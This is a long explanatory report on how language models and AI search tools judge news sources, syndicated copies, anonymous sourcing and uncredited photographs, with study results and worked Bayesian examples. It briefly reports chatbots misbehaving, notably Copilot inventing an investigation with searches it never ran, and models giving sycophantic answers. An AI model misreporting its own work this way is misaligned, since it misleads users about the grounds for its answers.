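If models can distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones, they should revise their answers more readily when the source is reliable. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and 132 real news sites. Each model answered a question with a numerical answer, then answered it again after being told that one of the sites had given a certain figure.

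The models hardly distinguished between the sites. Between a more reliable site and a less reliable one, they made the larger change for the more reliable one in 51% or 52% of cases, when chance alone would give 50%. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, but both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. In a check on two of the models, presenting the figure as a passage retrieved from the web made no real difference.

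Khan and colleagues found strong preferences between sources, but their task was different. Their models had to choose between two near-identical stories, with little except the outlet to go on. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, a model that already had an answer could check the new figure against it, and most of the figures were badly wrong, at two or three times the true value or a half or a third of it. Ashkinaze and colleagues also assigned the false figures to good and bad sites alike. A model that recognised a figure as absurd could therefore reject it regardless of the source, which may explain part of the weak result.

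When the researchers asked the models to rate a site before answering, the ratings correlated moderately with professional ones (0.41). The models' later answers followed their own ratings to a similar degree (0.46). The models therefore misjudged the reliability of some sites and only partly used their ratings when answering.

Zhang and colleagues separated these two problems by stating each source's record in the scenario. Two sources disagree. One has been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The model chooses whom to believe, and then the researchers swap the two records. A model that relies on them should change its choice. Several of the 13 models that they tested are recent:

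| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Choices changed by swapping the records (percentage points) | Choices changed by independent evidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

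All six models could identify the source with the better record, but Qwen3.8 didn't use this information when choosing between the sources. Zhang and colleagues don't treat any choice as correct because the scenario doesn't establish which answer is true, but Bayes' rule favours the source with the better record. If only two answers are possible, a source that is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, and a source that is right half the time has a ratio of 1. Without other evidence, the model should choose the better source every time, as GPT-6 Sol did.

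The last column shows how much the models' choices depended on whether reports came from separate original records or shared one. This had a large effect on GPT-5.4's choices, while the sources' past accuracy had almost none. GPT-6 Sol showed the reverse pattern. However, independence changed its choices by 42.3 points in another set of scenarios, which compared two speakers sharing one record with two speakers who each had their own. A model's sensitivity to a clue evidently depends on the other information it is given, so no single figure can describe how much weight it gives to unnamed or repeated sources.

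Real articles don't come with a score such as "seven out of eight". A chatbot reading the takeover story would have to find or remember the newspaper's record on merger reports, and the two unnamed people have no record that anyone outside the newsroom could look up.

How a claim reaches the model also matters. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that the same wrong answer swayed models far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user believed it. Answers from a lookup tool that the model had called were especially persuasive. A chatbot also receives search results through a tool, so it may give them some extra credence whatever their quality, though a list of web pages differs from a single official answer.

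A prestigious source can also make a false claim more persuasive. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that four models moved further towards clearly false claims as the stated source became more authoritative, with the World Health Organization at the top of the scale. The effect reversed when claims were worded in absolute terms, and the models resisted more authoritative sources more.

### Teaching models to use credibility

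In 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein studied which evidence most influences models' answers. They examined the evidence's relevance and style, but not who had supplied it. The same year, Ruotong Pan and colleagues trained models to use information about a source's credibility when writing an answer, a method they called credibility-aware generation. This method depends on someone supplying that information. For an unnamed banker, the information could describe the newspaper and perhaps how the banker knew about the talks, but not the banker's own track record.

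Later work has looked for simpler methods. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that asking a model to rate the source before answering made its answers more sensitive to reliability. Telling models to combine old and new evidence in proportion to the source's reliability had the same effect, but it also made them revise their answers too readily and abandon more correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt on three Qwen models. In Qwen3.5-27B, swapping the sources' records had an effect of 1.0 percentage points, which rose to 25.6 when the relevant facts about the sources were repeated just before the question. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence to an organised list of the same facts raised it to 64.4. A second model of the same size improved to 65.0, but a 9-billion-parameter model hardly changed. For a RAG developer, this suggests putting a source's description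 next to the claim it supports, with an instruction on how to use it.

General appeals to fairness did worse. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any outlet, which made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. When Dai and colleagues asked for unbiased citations, the citations became more biased in nearly all cases. By contrast, when Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to put price first in a shopping task, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. Models seem more reliable at following instructions about what to weigh than requests to be impartial.

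Developers can also reward good handling of sources during training. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a marking scheme for answers based on conflicting pages. An answer passes one of its tests if it states which source supports which position, and fails if it just says that "some sources say yes, others say no". On the takeover story, an answer could pass by reporting that the newspaper's unnamed sources describe advanced talks and that company A denies the talks. The test doesn't cover which side deserves more belief.

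### "A person familiar with the matter"

Language models can at least recognise "people familiar with" as a reference to anonymous sources. Vincent and colleagues included "according to people familiar with..." as an example in the instructions for their source-labelling test. In a story about the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Llama 3.1 correctly labelled "the two people familiar with the board's deliberations" as anonymous sources.

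Across all types of source, the best model found 77% of the sourced statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the source correctly in 88.5% of the statements it found. But no model found more than about 35% of the explanations of why a source belonged in the story. The researchers had to revise their instructions 40 times, and found that anonymous sources were the hardest type for models to identify. Newer models may do better, but Zhang and colleagues' results show that a model can identify a clue perfectly and still not use it.

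*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) compares labelled and anonymous sources. It gives a model the same objection to its answer, either labelled as an expert's or unlabelled, and checks whether the resulting changes fix errors or create them. But the objection comes from another AI assistant, and no newspaper vouches for it.

Researchers could run a direct test with *FactAppeal* (2025), a collection of news text that marks the source of each factual claim. Where a claim had a source, the text named it 64% of the time and left it unnamed 35% of the time. The unnamed sources include reports and expert documents (24%), officials (17%) and sources whose type the text doesn't reveal (19%), so researchers would first have to pick out the people whose identity a journalist had agreed to protect.

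The researcher could then keep the claim and the outlet fixed, change only the description of the source, and record how the model's stated probability changes. The test would need both true and false claims, with outcomes known to the researcher but unavailable to the model. Otherwise, a model that assigned a low probability to every claim from an unnamed source would score as well as one that did so only when the claim was false.

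## How should reposts and syndicated copies be counted?

A chatbot that searches for the takeover story may retrieve twelve pages about talks between A and B, although only one newspaper spoke to the two people familiar with the matter. How much the other eleven pages add depends on what each site did before publishing.

Copying is common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection and would have missed many of the matching articles.

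### What the eleven sites may have done

Some of the sites may have reprinted the article under licence. Local papers do this with news agency stories, and papers with the same owner share articles. Metales and colleagues labelled 150 pairs of articles that their software had matched and judged that 123 shared an origin. Of these, 52 carried the same agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were other licensed material, 8 reproduced the same press release and one involved an aggregator. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers checked a sample. A reader may notice an agency credit but is less likely to know that two local papers have the same owner.

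Other sites may have summarised the story and credited the newspaper, but their summaries may leave out the word "advanced" or the description of the sources.

Rewrites that hide their origin, perhaps behind the phrase "sources say", are harder to deal with because they look like independent reports.

A follow-up adds independent evidence only if it has its own source, such as a third person or a document, and only for the parts the reporter checked. If the third person confirms the talks but doesn't know the price, there are two independent reports of the talks but still only one of the $40 price. A system therefore needs to count reports separately for each claim.

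Some newsrooms make it easier to tell where a fact came from. *Associated Press to increase attribution to other news sites and sources* describes staff rules under which the agency credits other outlets for facts it hasn't gathered or confirmed itself, and credits itself for the rest.

### What a second report is worth

The earlier example started with odds of 1 to 4 that the claim was true. One report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised the probability from 20% to 43%. If a second newspaper finds its own sources and its report also has a ratio of 3, the odds become 1/4 × 3 × 3, or 9 to 4, which is a probability of 69%.

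Now suppose a system retrieves ten copies of the first report and treats them as independent. It multiplies the odds by 3 ten times and gets about 14,762 to 1, a probability of over 99.99%. The correct figure is still 43%, because the copies add no evidence to the first report.

Often a system can't be sure whether the second outlet copied. Let c be the probability that the outlet repeats the first report whether or not the claim is true. If it doesn't copy, it does its own reporting, and publishes the claim with probability p if the claim is true and q if it is false. The likelihood ratio of its report is then:

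(c + (1 − c)p) / (c + (1 − c)q)

The top line is the probability that the outlet publishes if the claim is true, either by copying or through its own work. The bottom line is the same probability if the claim is false. With c = 0.9, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the top is 0.96 and the bottom is 0.92, so the ratio is about 1.04 and the second report raises the probability by only one percentage point. Other values of c give these results:

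| Chance that the second outlet copied (c) | Likelihood ratio of its report | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 44% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 43% |

Even a 50% chance of copying removes most of the second report's value. An independent report adds 26 percentage points, but at c = 0.5 the gain is only 7.

Small ratios add up, though. If all eleven follow-up stories have a ratio of 1.04, together they raise the probability from 43% to about 54.5%. That is reasonable only if each site decided for itself whether to check the story. If one company owns all eleven sites and an editor at head office decided for all of them, the eleven stories should count as one.

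The formula also assumes that whether a site copies a story doesn't depend on whether the story is true. If editors recognise and reject some false stories, a repost is slight evidence that a story is true. For example, if a site reposts 95% of the true stories it sees and 85% of the false ones, a repost has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. A repost gives no reason to lower the probability that a story is true, but at least one model has done so. Metales and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro false claims about invented people. It accepted 64% of them when it saw a single report, but none when it saw three copies with a note that they all came from one agency story. It rejected true claims about invented people in the same way. When a model learns that three reports are copies, it should reduce their combined weight to that of one report, but no further.

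### When "count each source once" goes wrong

Reports can also overlap without being copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution. If k estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose twelve analysts estimate what B is worth, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they all use the same accounts. Together, their estimates are as informative as about 1.8 independent ones (12/6.5), and adding more analysts like them could never raise that number above 2.

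Shao and colleagues built an artificial test for yes-or-no claims in which two sources each produced three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. They varied how much the reports from one source shared errors. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.7 and 1.3 at intermediate levels of dependence, and exactly one only when they were pure copies.

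The researchers then told four models to count each source once. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044, which is like missing the correct probability by about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases and improved slightly. The instruction hurt Claude Haiku 5.5 when the errors were unrelated and helped it when the reports were copies. The prompts stated how dependent the reports were, which no news article does, but the results are still a reason for caution about applying the rule to follow-up stories that have their own sources.

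Models can also recognise that sources share an origin and still count them as independent. Medical researchers often publish several papers about one clinical trial, and Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models count these as separate studies. They asked GPT-5.5 which of two papers came from a new trial, and it answered correctly all ten times in each of three cases. But in a separate task weighing the evidence, it counted another paper from the original trial as independent support every time. In two later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four runs in five to none. Five cases are very few, but they suggest that developers should group reports by origin before a model weighs them, rather than rely on the model to do so unprompted.

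### Do AI products cite the original or a copy?

The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) describes a test of eight AI search tools by researchers at Columbia University. They took excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked every tool to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Across 1,600 queries, more than 60% of the answers were wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. An ordinary Google search had returned the original article among the first three results for every excerpt.

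Some of the tools linked to copies. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, but its paid version cited syndicated copies of three of the ten Tribune articles, and its free version cited an unofficial copy of one. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a USA Today article that Yahoo News had republished.

The Tow Center gave examples of this behaviour but no overall rate. It ran each query once, and few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt. The tests took place in February 2025, and the companies have since released much better models, so the error rates are mostly of historical interest.

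The Tow Center's earlier test, *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), found that ChatGPT attributed a New York Times article about an endangered whale to DMS Retail, a site that had plagiarised the whole piece. The Times blocked OpenAI's crawlers, so the copy may have been the only version ChatGPT could read. But ChatGPT also cited a syndicated copy of an MIT Technology Review article, although it was allowed to crawl the original.

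No 2026 study seems to have repeated the Tow Center's test on current products. The Canadian audit by Bridgman and Owen comes closest. With web search on, the chatbots covered the distinctive reporting of paywalled articles in 64% of answers, compared with 70% for free articles. The researchers think the chatbots mostly found free versions elsewhere, though in some logs the chatbots cited paywalled pages directly. Bridgman and Owen didn't count how often a chatbot cited a copy instead of the original.

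BuzzStream's *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations* found that 6.2% of the AI citations of news in its data went to syndicated articles. BuzzStream, which sells marketing software, looked for copies on Yahoo and MSN and for authors who didn't belong to the publication, so it would have missed a rewrite under a new byline. The figure suggests that AI citations of licensed copies are fairly uncommon, but it is weak evidence of how often disguised copies are cited.

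### Finding the originating report

The simplest clue that an article is a repost is a credit such as "first reported by". Researchers who traced 501 merger rumours to their origins followed these credits from article to article. But a rewrite may omit the credit, and the Associated Press lets its writers place it two or three paragraphs into a story, where chunking can separate it from the claim. An article with a credit may also be independent reporting, because the AP credits the outlet that broke a story even when its own report is "substantially our own work". A system that ignored every article with such a credit would discard some of the best independent evidence.

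Web pages can also contain a canonical link, a line of code that marks the preferred address for search engines. On a syndicated copy, it should point to the original. In *AI Search and Syndicated Content*, search consultant Gabe (2025) warns that search engines treat the link only as a hint and that some syndication partners insist on pointing it at their own copy. Gabe checked nine publishers whose articles also ran on Yahoo or MSN and found that AI search tools sometimes cited the original, sometimes the copy and sometimes both. Canonical links helped some publishers, but not reliably.

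Publication times help too, since a copy can't appear before its original. But sites change the date when they update a page, and the earliest page in a set of search results may only be the first copy. In the groups of copies that Metales and colleagues found, the earliest article was often on the site of a newspaper that carried Associated Press or Canadian Press stories. If the original is behind a paywall or its publisher blocks the crawler, the system can't retrieve it and may credit the oldest copy it can find.

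Software can find copies by comparing their text. Metales and colleagues' program broke each article into overlapping five-word phrases and linked two articles if the phrases they shared made up at least 60% of the distinct phrases in the two combined. To test it, the researchers edited 200 articles as a local paper might, removing the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. The program linked 92% of these to their originals. When three language models each reworded the same 200 articles, the program linked none of the 600 rewrites.

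A system that detects most reposts can still miss some when there are many. If each of eleven reposts independently has an 8% chance of escaping detection, there is a 60% chance that at least one is missed and looks like a second source.

For rewrites, Metales and colleagues instead measured what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later article was missing from the earlier one. If the share was under 40%, they treated the later article as a copy. This test caught 91% of one model's rewrites, and 74% when they told the model to add invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

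The method compares names and figures but ignores what an article asserts about them. Suppose a story reports that company A is in talks to buy company B for $40 a share, and A denies it. A short report of the denial could contain almost the same names and figures as the original story. The program might then discard the report as a copy, and the user would never hear about the denial.

Removing copies helped models that are easily influenced by repetition. Researchers inserted claims into real articles, then showed a model called phi4 either every report of a claim or one report from each group of copies. Showing one per group reduced the share of false claims phi4 accepted from 67% to 14% when the copies were rewrites, and to 34% when the rewrites contained invented details. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, that share fell by 10 points,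 because repetition had also made it more likely to accept true claims.

### Copied mistakes

Identical wrong answers from two students are a stronger sign of copying than identical correct answers, which may only mean that both studied. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, turned this idea into a method for detecting copying between websites.

In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is entirely correct. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, and the fifth added errors of its own. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers because the copies count the third source's mistakes again. The first and second sources agree on three researchers, but all three answers are right, so their agreement is weak evidence of copying.

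A shared error can be much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct detail. Suppose two newspapers each get 80% of details right, there are 50 equally likely ways to get a detail wrong, and a newspaper that copies takes 80% of its details from the other. Under Dong and colleagues' formulas, a shared correct detail is only 1.2 times as likely if one newspaper copied than if both worked independently, while a shared wrong detail is about 200 times as likely. The ratio for errors is lower when the sources are careless, because they make more mistakes independently. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example with two sources that are right only a fifth of the time, where one shared error is about 49 times as likely under copying.

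So if the newspaper misprints the year company B was founded and four of the eleven sites print the same wrong year, those four probably copied it from the newspaper or from one another.

Detecting copied mistakes requires knowing which details are wrong, but working that out requires knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues start by trusting every source equally, then repeatedly update their estimates of who copied, which answers are true and how accurate each source is, until the accuracy estimates settle. They allow for copying from the first round because otherwise a source with many copiers could win the first vote, and its mistakes would be accepted as facts. A suspected copier keeps part of its vote. If there is a 90% chance that it copied, and copiers take 80% of their details from other sources, it keeps 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, of a vote.

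The method was tested on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer science books. The results were checked against the covers of 100 of the books. A simple majority vote gave the right authors for 71% of them. Accuracy rose to 79% when the method allowed for the shops' accuracy alone, 83% when it allowed for copying alone, and 89% when it combined both with a measure of similarity between author lists. A vote among the ten most copied shops was right for 58%, so having many copiers was not a sign of accuracy.

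Copying is harder to detect in news, because a takeover story may contain only a handful of checkable details, while the bookshops had many listings to compare. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method stops working when sites copy from a good source, because there are few mistakes to share. It also notes that sites may copy from a common source, or from a copy of a copy, which makes it harder to establish who copied whom. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests that a source is more likely to be a partial copier if the material it shares with another source is much more or much less accurate than the rest of its work.

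A shared mistake also shows only where the incorrect detail came from. A reporter might take B's founding year from the newspaper's article and still confirm the talks with a separate source. Discarding the whole story because of the wrong year would lose that confirmation.

### Two newspapers, one banker

Suppose a second newspaper reports the talks two hours later and cites "a person with knowledge of the discussions". Its reporter spoke to someone rather than copying the first story, but the same banker may have called both newspapers, perhaps to draw out a rival bidder. Each newspaper has promised to protect its source, so they can't compare names, and both may believe their reports are independent. Or the newspapers may have had different sources who both heard about the talks from the same colleague.

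Suppose there is a 50% chance that the same banker was behind both reports and would have got the story into the second newspaper whether or not it was true. As a rough estimate, the formula for copying then gives the second report a ratio of 1.33, which raises the probability to 50% instead of 69%. This may discount the second report a little too much, because the newspaper's editors also judged the banker credible. Their judgement is some evidence that the banker is in a position to know, but it is less protection against the banker misleading both newspapers in the same way.

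No software can reliably find such cases. Metales and colleagues collected pairs of differently worded articles with similar headlines. Two of the researchers agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports of the same event and that 63 came from the same source, such as one agency story or one interview. Their test based on names and figures recognised only 11 of the 63. A careful reader of those articles could at least see the connection, but when two newspapers both cite unnamed people, there may be no visible sign that they share a source.

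Differences between the reports can suggest that they came from separate sources. If one newspaper reports when A's board will vote and the other reports which bank is lending the money, separate sources are more likely than if both report only the $40 price. But one adviser could know all of this and give each newspaper a different part.

### Using a copy to read the original

A repost adds no weight to the claim, but it can still show what the newspaper wrote. If the original is behind a paywall and a licensed reprint is free, the chatbot can read the reprint and learn that two people familiar with the matter described the talks as advanced. The evidence is still the newspaper's report, so the chatbot should use the likelihood ratio for that report. The reprinting site's reputation matters only for judging whether it copied the text faithfully.

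A licensed reprint with the newspaper's byline is a better guide to the original text than an uncredited copy like the one on DMS Retail, where nobody is responsible for changes. Even honest reprints may be incomplete, because local papers often cut agency stories from the end, where company A's denial may appear. Comparing several reprints can reveal such cuts, as long as the sites didn't all copy the same shortened version.

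Reposts can also go out of date. If the newspaper corrects the price to $38, some of the eleven sites may never update their copies, and a chatbot that picks the price that appears on the most pages would keep outputting $40.

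## What can be inferred from an image without a credit?

One of the eleven sites that repeated the takeover story ran it with an uncredited photograph of the two chief executives. A chatbot that reads only text gets at most the caption and perhaps the alternative text for blind readers. If the caption is "The two leaders met last month", the chatbot has one more unattributed claim and can't compare it with the photograph. A model that accepts images can look at the picture but still has to work out where it came from.

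### What a credit contains, and why it goes missing

A full credit names the photographer and the agency, as in "AP Photo/Alberto Saiz", so an editor with doubts can ask the agency for the original file. Other credits are less informative. "Handout" means that someone, often a party to the story such as a company's press office, chose and supplied the picture. A credit to a social media user may name the person who filmed the event or someone who only reposted the video.

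Many credits disappear through carelessness. The Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, an older study of television news, found that broadcasters credited only 16% of the amateur footage they showed over three weeks. Producers complained that newsroom systems detached credits from pictures and that graphics templates had no space for them. A site that scrapes articles may also copy a picture without its caption.

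Some publishers leave out photographers' names because naming them could put somebody in danger at a protest or in a war. The New York Times said it removed data from image files to protect journalists, according to Selling Stock's *No Credit On 97% Of Images Newspapers Publish Online*. Technical managers at some other publications admitted they did it mostly out of habit. A site that has stolen a photograph, or knows the photograph doesn't show what the site claims, also has a reason to drop the credit.

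### Authenticity, caption and claim

An uncredited photograph raises three questions. Is the image authentic? Does it show what the caption describes? Does it support the article's claim?

Suppose the picture of the two chief executives is a genuine photograph from a 2022 industry conference. A caption dating the meeting to last month would be false. But even with an accurate caption giving the conference and year, the picture would not be evidence of takeover talks.

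Most news photographs illustrate a story but aren't evidence for its claims. Leetaru (2016), in *news imagery metadata and iphones as news cameras*, examined 1.3 million images that news sites around the world published online over 48 hours. Among those with a date in the file, just over a third were from the previous 24 hours. More than a quarter were over a year old, because outlets reuse file and stock pictures.

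The picture does matter if the article's evidence for the talks is a photograph of both executives leaving a merger lawyer's office on Sunday night. The argument then depends on when and where the photograph was taken, and a chatbot would need to check both before relying on the story.

An altered image can also show a real scene. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (December 2026) examined a picture of Khanna, an American congressman, watching a football game with his father. The picture had an AI watermark because somebody had digitally altered parts of it to protect the family's privacy, and a version without the AI editing later became available. A system that treated the watermark as proof of a fake would have wrongly concluded that the scene was not real.

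### How much a missing credit should raise suspicion

The following figures are invented. Suppose 5% of the pictures on sites like this one are misused, meaning fake or wrongly captioned. Suppose 80% of misused pictures lack a credit, and so do 60% of the rest. A missing credit has a likelihood ratio of 80/60, or 1.33. It raises the odds of misuse from 5:95 to about 6.7:95, and the probability from 5% to 6.6%.

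A credit would be somewhat more informative in this example. It appears on 20% of misused pictures and 40% of sound ones, so it halves the odds of misuse and lowers the probability to 2.6%. But anyone can type a photographer's name under a picture, and if dishonest sites often did so, a credit would be weaker evidence.

Even proof that the photograph was misused would count mainly against the site that chose it. The newspaper's two sources described the talks before the site added the photograph, so a wrong picture is no reason to doubt their account.

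### Searching for earlier copies

A better check is to look for the same picture elsewhere. A reverse image search turns a photograph into a digital fingerprint based on its colours, shapes and textures, and looks for matches in a database of pictures. The fact-checking system in *RW-Post* (2026) sorts the results into near-duplicates, other pictures of the same event, and unrelated images. It compares the near-duplicates with the original to find signs of tampering, and compares the text on the pages found with the caption.

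A photograph can't be newer than its earliest known copy. If the photograph of the executives appeared in a 2022 conference report, it was not taken last month. An early copy may also have the full caption and credit that later sites dropped. Pictures of the same event from other angles can confirm the place and sometimes show who else was in the room.

A search that finds no earlier copy of an image proves much less than one that does. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) points out that search tools often find nothing. A picture that a bystander took this morning also has no earlier copies to find.

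Without a credit, an investigator has to work from the picture itself. Shop signs, number plates, vegetation and building styles narrow down the place, and maps or street-level photographs can confirm it. Shadows, leaves on the trees and local weather records help to test the date. A mismatch is usually more informative than a match. Snow on the ground rules out a caption that places the scene in Madrid in July, but sunshine does little to confirm it because nearly every July day there is sunny. A picture of two executives in a hotel ballroom has few clues to either place or date.

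Occasionally someone can find the person who made the image. RNZ (2025) described how the news agency AFP traced one viral picture, with over a million views, to a web developer in the Philippines, who said he had created it "for fun" with Google's image generator.

### Data inside the file

An image file can hold a credit that readers don't see on the page. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, defines fields for the creator, credit line, copyright notice, caption, date and location. Photographers and agencies fill these in, and free software can read them, so a RAG system that downloaded the file could too.

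Most image files on news sites have nothing in those fields. Every month, an IPTC crawler checks the main photograph in up to 20 recent articles from each of several hundred publishers. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that on 1 November 2026 the crawler analysed 7,350 images from 477 publishers and found IPTC data in 9.9% of the images and none at 377 of the publishers. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* reports that a mid-2026 run found the creator's name in 7.1% of images and a caption in 4.4%.

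IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) compares the results with two earlier surveys by the company IMATAG, which sampled every large image on a page rather than just the main one. The share of images with an embedded credit or copyright notice was 8% in 2018 and 7.7% in September 2026, while the share with no embedded data of any kind grew from 80% to 89.3%. Between 2019 and 2026, the share with credit data fell from 31% to zero at The Washington Post, rose from zero to 95% at USA Today, and stayed at zero at The New York Times. The networks that deliver web pages often discard the data when they automatically shrink pictures, without anyone at the newspaper deciding to remove it. The IPTC usually can't tell whether this happened or the publisher never embedded any data.

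These real figures limit how much a missing embedded credit can raise suspicion of misuse. In September, 92.3% of the images had no embedded credit or copyright notice, and presumably nearly all of them were sound. Even if every misused image lacked both, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.923, or about 1.08, which would raise a 5% suspicion to 5.4%.

Embedded data can also be wrong. Anyone with editing software can change the fields, and the crawler checks only whether a field is empty.

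### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, AI companies and news organisations, designed Content Credentials to make such changes detectable. They work like this:

1. A camera, editing program or image generator records statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the camera model, the edits or the AI system that made it.
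2. It calculates a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the picture data, and stores the hash with the assertions. This ties the record to that exact file, a link that C2PA calls a hard binding.
3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which usually travels inside the image file.
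4. Software that later checks the picture recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted issuers.

A program that exports an edited version can add a new manifest, so the file builds up a history. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust in any of this history depends on who signed it. A valid signature shows that this signer made these statements and that nobody has changed the picture since. It doesn't show that the statements are true, and a camera could sign a picture of a staged handshake as easily as one of a real meeting. The signature also doesn't cover a caption that a website adds later.

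Hardly any news photographs have these credentials when they reach the reader. In July 2026 the IPTC found them in 15 of 6,845 images, according to its *C2PA content credentials* (2026). Thirteen passed the check. One failed because the picture data no longer matched the hash, which typically happens when a delivery network recompresses an image, and one had an expired certificate. By November the share had risen from 0.22% to 0.54%, or about 40 images.

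Because so few images carry credentials, a missing one is almost no evidence. By the same calculation as before, it could raise a 5% suspicion to at most 5.03%.

OpenAI was the most frequent signer in July, with six images. The IPTC signed four, all on its own website, and the rest came from the design software companies Adobe and Canva. None came from a camera maker or a news agency. A valid credential from OpenAI is useful mainly as a sign that AI made or edited the picture, so a system that counted every valid credential in a picture's favour would misread it.

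Social media platforms use the same data to label AI content, but they miss a lot of it, so a picture without an AI label may still be AI-made. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with AI tools and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), one reason is that LinkedIn reads C2PA manifests but ignores the ordinary metadata field that Meta's image generator fills in, while Instagram appears to do the opposite.

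AI detectors also raise false alarms. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool.

### How well chatbots trace a photograph

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a Tow Center test of seven chatbots, counting two versions of ChatGPT. The researchers gave each one ten photographs by photojournalists from prominent agencies and asked whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. A reverse image search would have answered these questions fairly quickly. Of 280 queries, only 14 produced the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model, did best, getting all three right just over a quarter of the time.

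Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for that description instead of the image itself. The same description can fit thousands of photographs. One version of ChatGPT mistook an earthquake-damaged house in Morocco for a shelled one in Ukraine because both pictures showed a partly collapsed kitchen ceiling. Grok placed a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia in Venice, Italy, because somebody in it was wearing a "Venice Beach" T-shirt. Copilot invented an investigation, including searches it hadn't run, and credited a picture from the Myanmar earthquake to a "John Smith" in Moscow.

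Every chatbot also labeled at least one of the real photographs as AI-generated. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters picture from Gaza on the grounds that a thorough search had found no copy at any news agency. That would be a fair argument if the search could reliably find agency photographs, but it missed this one.

These models are old now, and ten photographs is a small set. A much larger test from October 2026 asked a different question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviScene*, gave models 1,527 images without captions and asked whether the situation in each was factual. An AI-generated picture of a real event counted as sound. The models judged the images first by eye, and then with up to 24 steps of web search, reverse image search and reading:

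| Model | Sound images accepted, by eye → with search | False images rejected, by eye → with search | Right and well supported, by eye → with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% → 84% | 72% → 72% | 4% → 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72% → 84% | 80% → 79% | 9% → 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% → 30% | 97% → 95% | 6% → 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79% → 51% | 52% → 93% | 2% → 43% |

Searching helped the models find evidence far more than it helped them reach the right verdict. Without searching, they often gave the right verdict but could hardly ever give adequate grounds for it. Searching also made Qwen much more likely to reject images, including nearly half of the sound ones. After extra training on examples of good investigations, Qwen accepted 80% of the sound images and rejected 78% of the false ones.

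Gemini 3.1 Pro caught nearly every false image, but only because it also rejected most of the sound ones. With search, its "false" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 95/70, or about 1.35. That would raise a 5% probability that an image is false to 6.6%, no larger an increase than the missing credit produced in the invented example. The same verdict from GPT-5.5 has a ratio of about 4.5 and would raise the probability to 19%.

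These ratios may not carry over to ordinary news pages. Three-quarters of the test images were false, and Wang and colleagues had many of them generated with deliberate errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash also graded all the answers, including its own. However, the researchers blocked fact-checking websites, which a chatbot could normally use.

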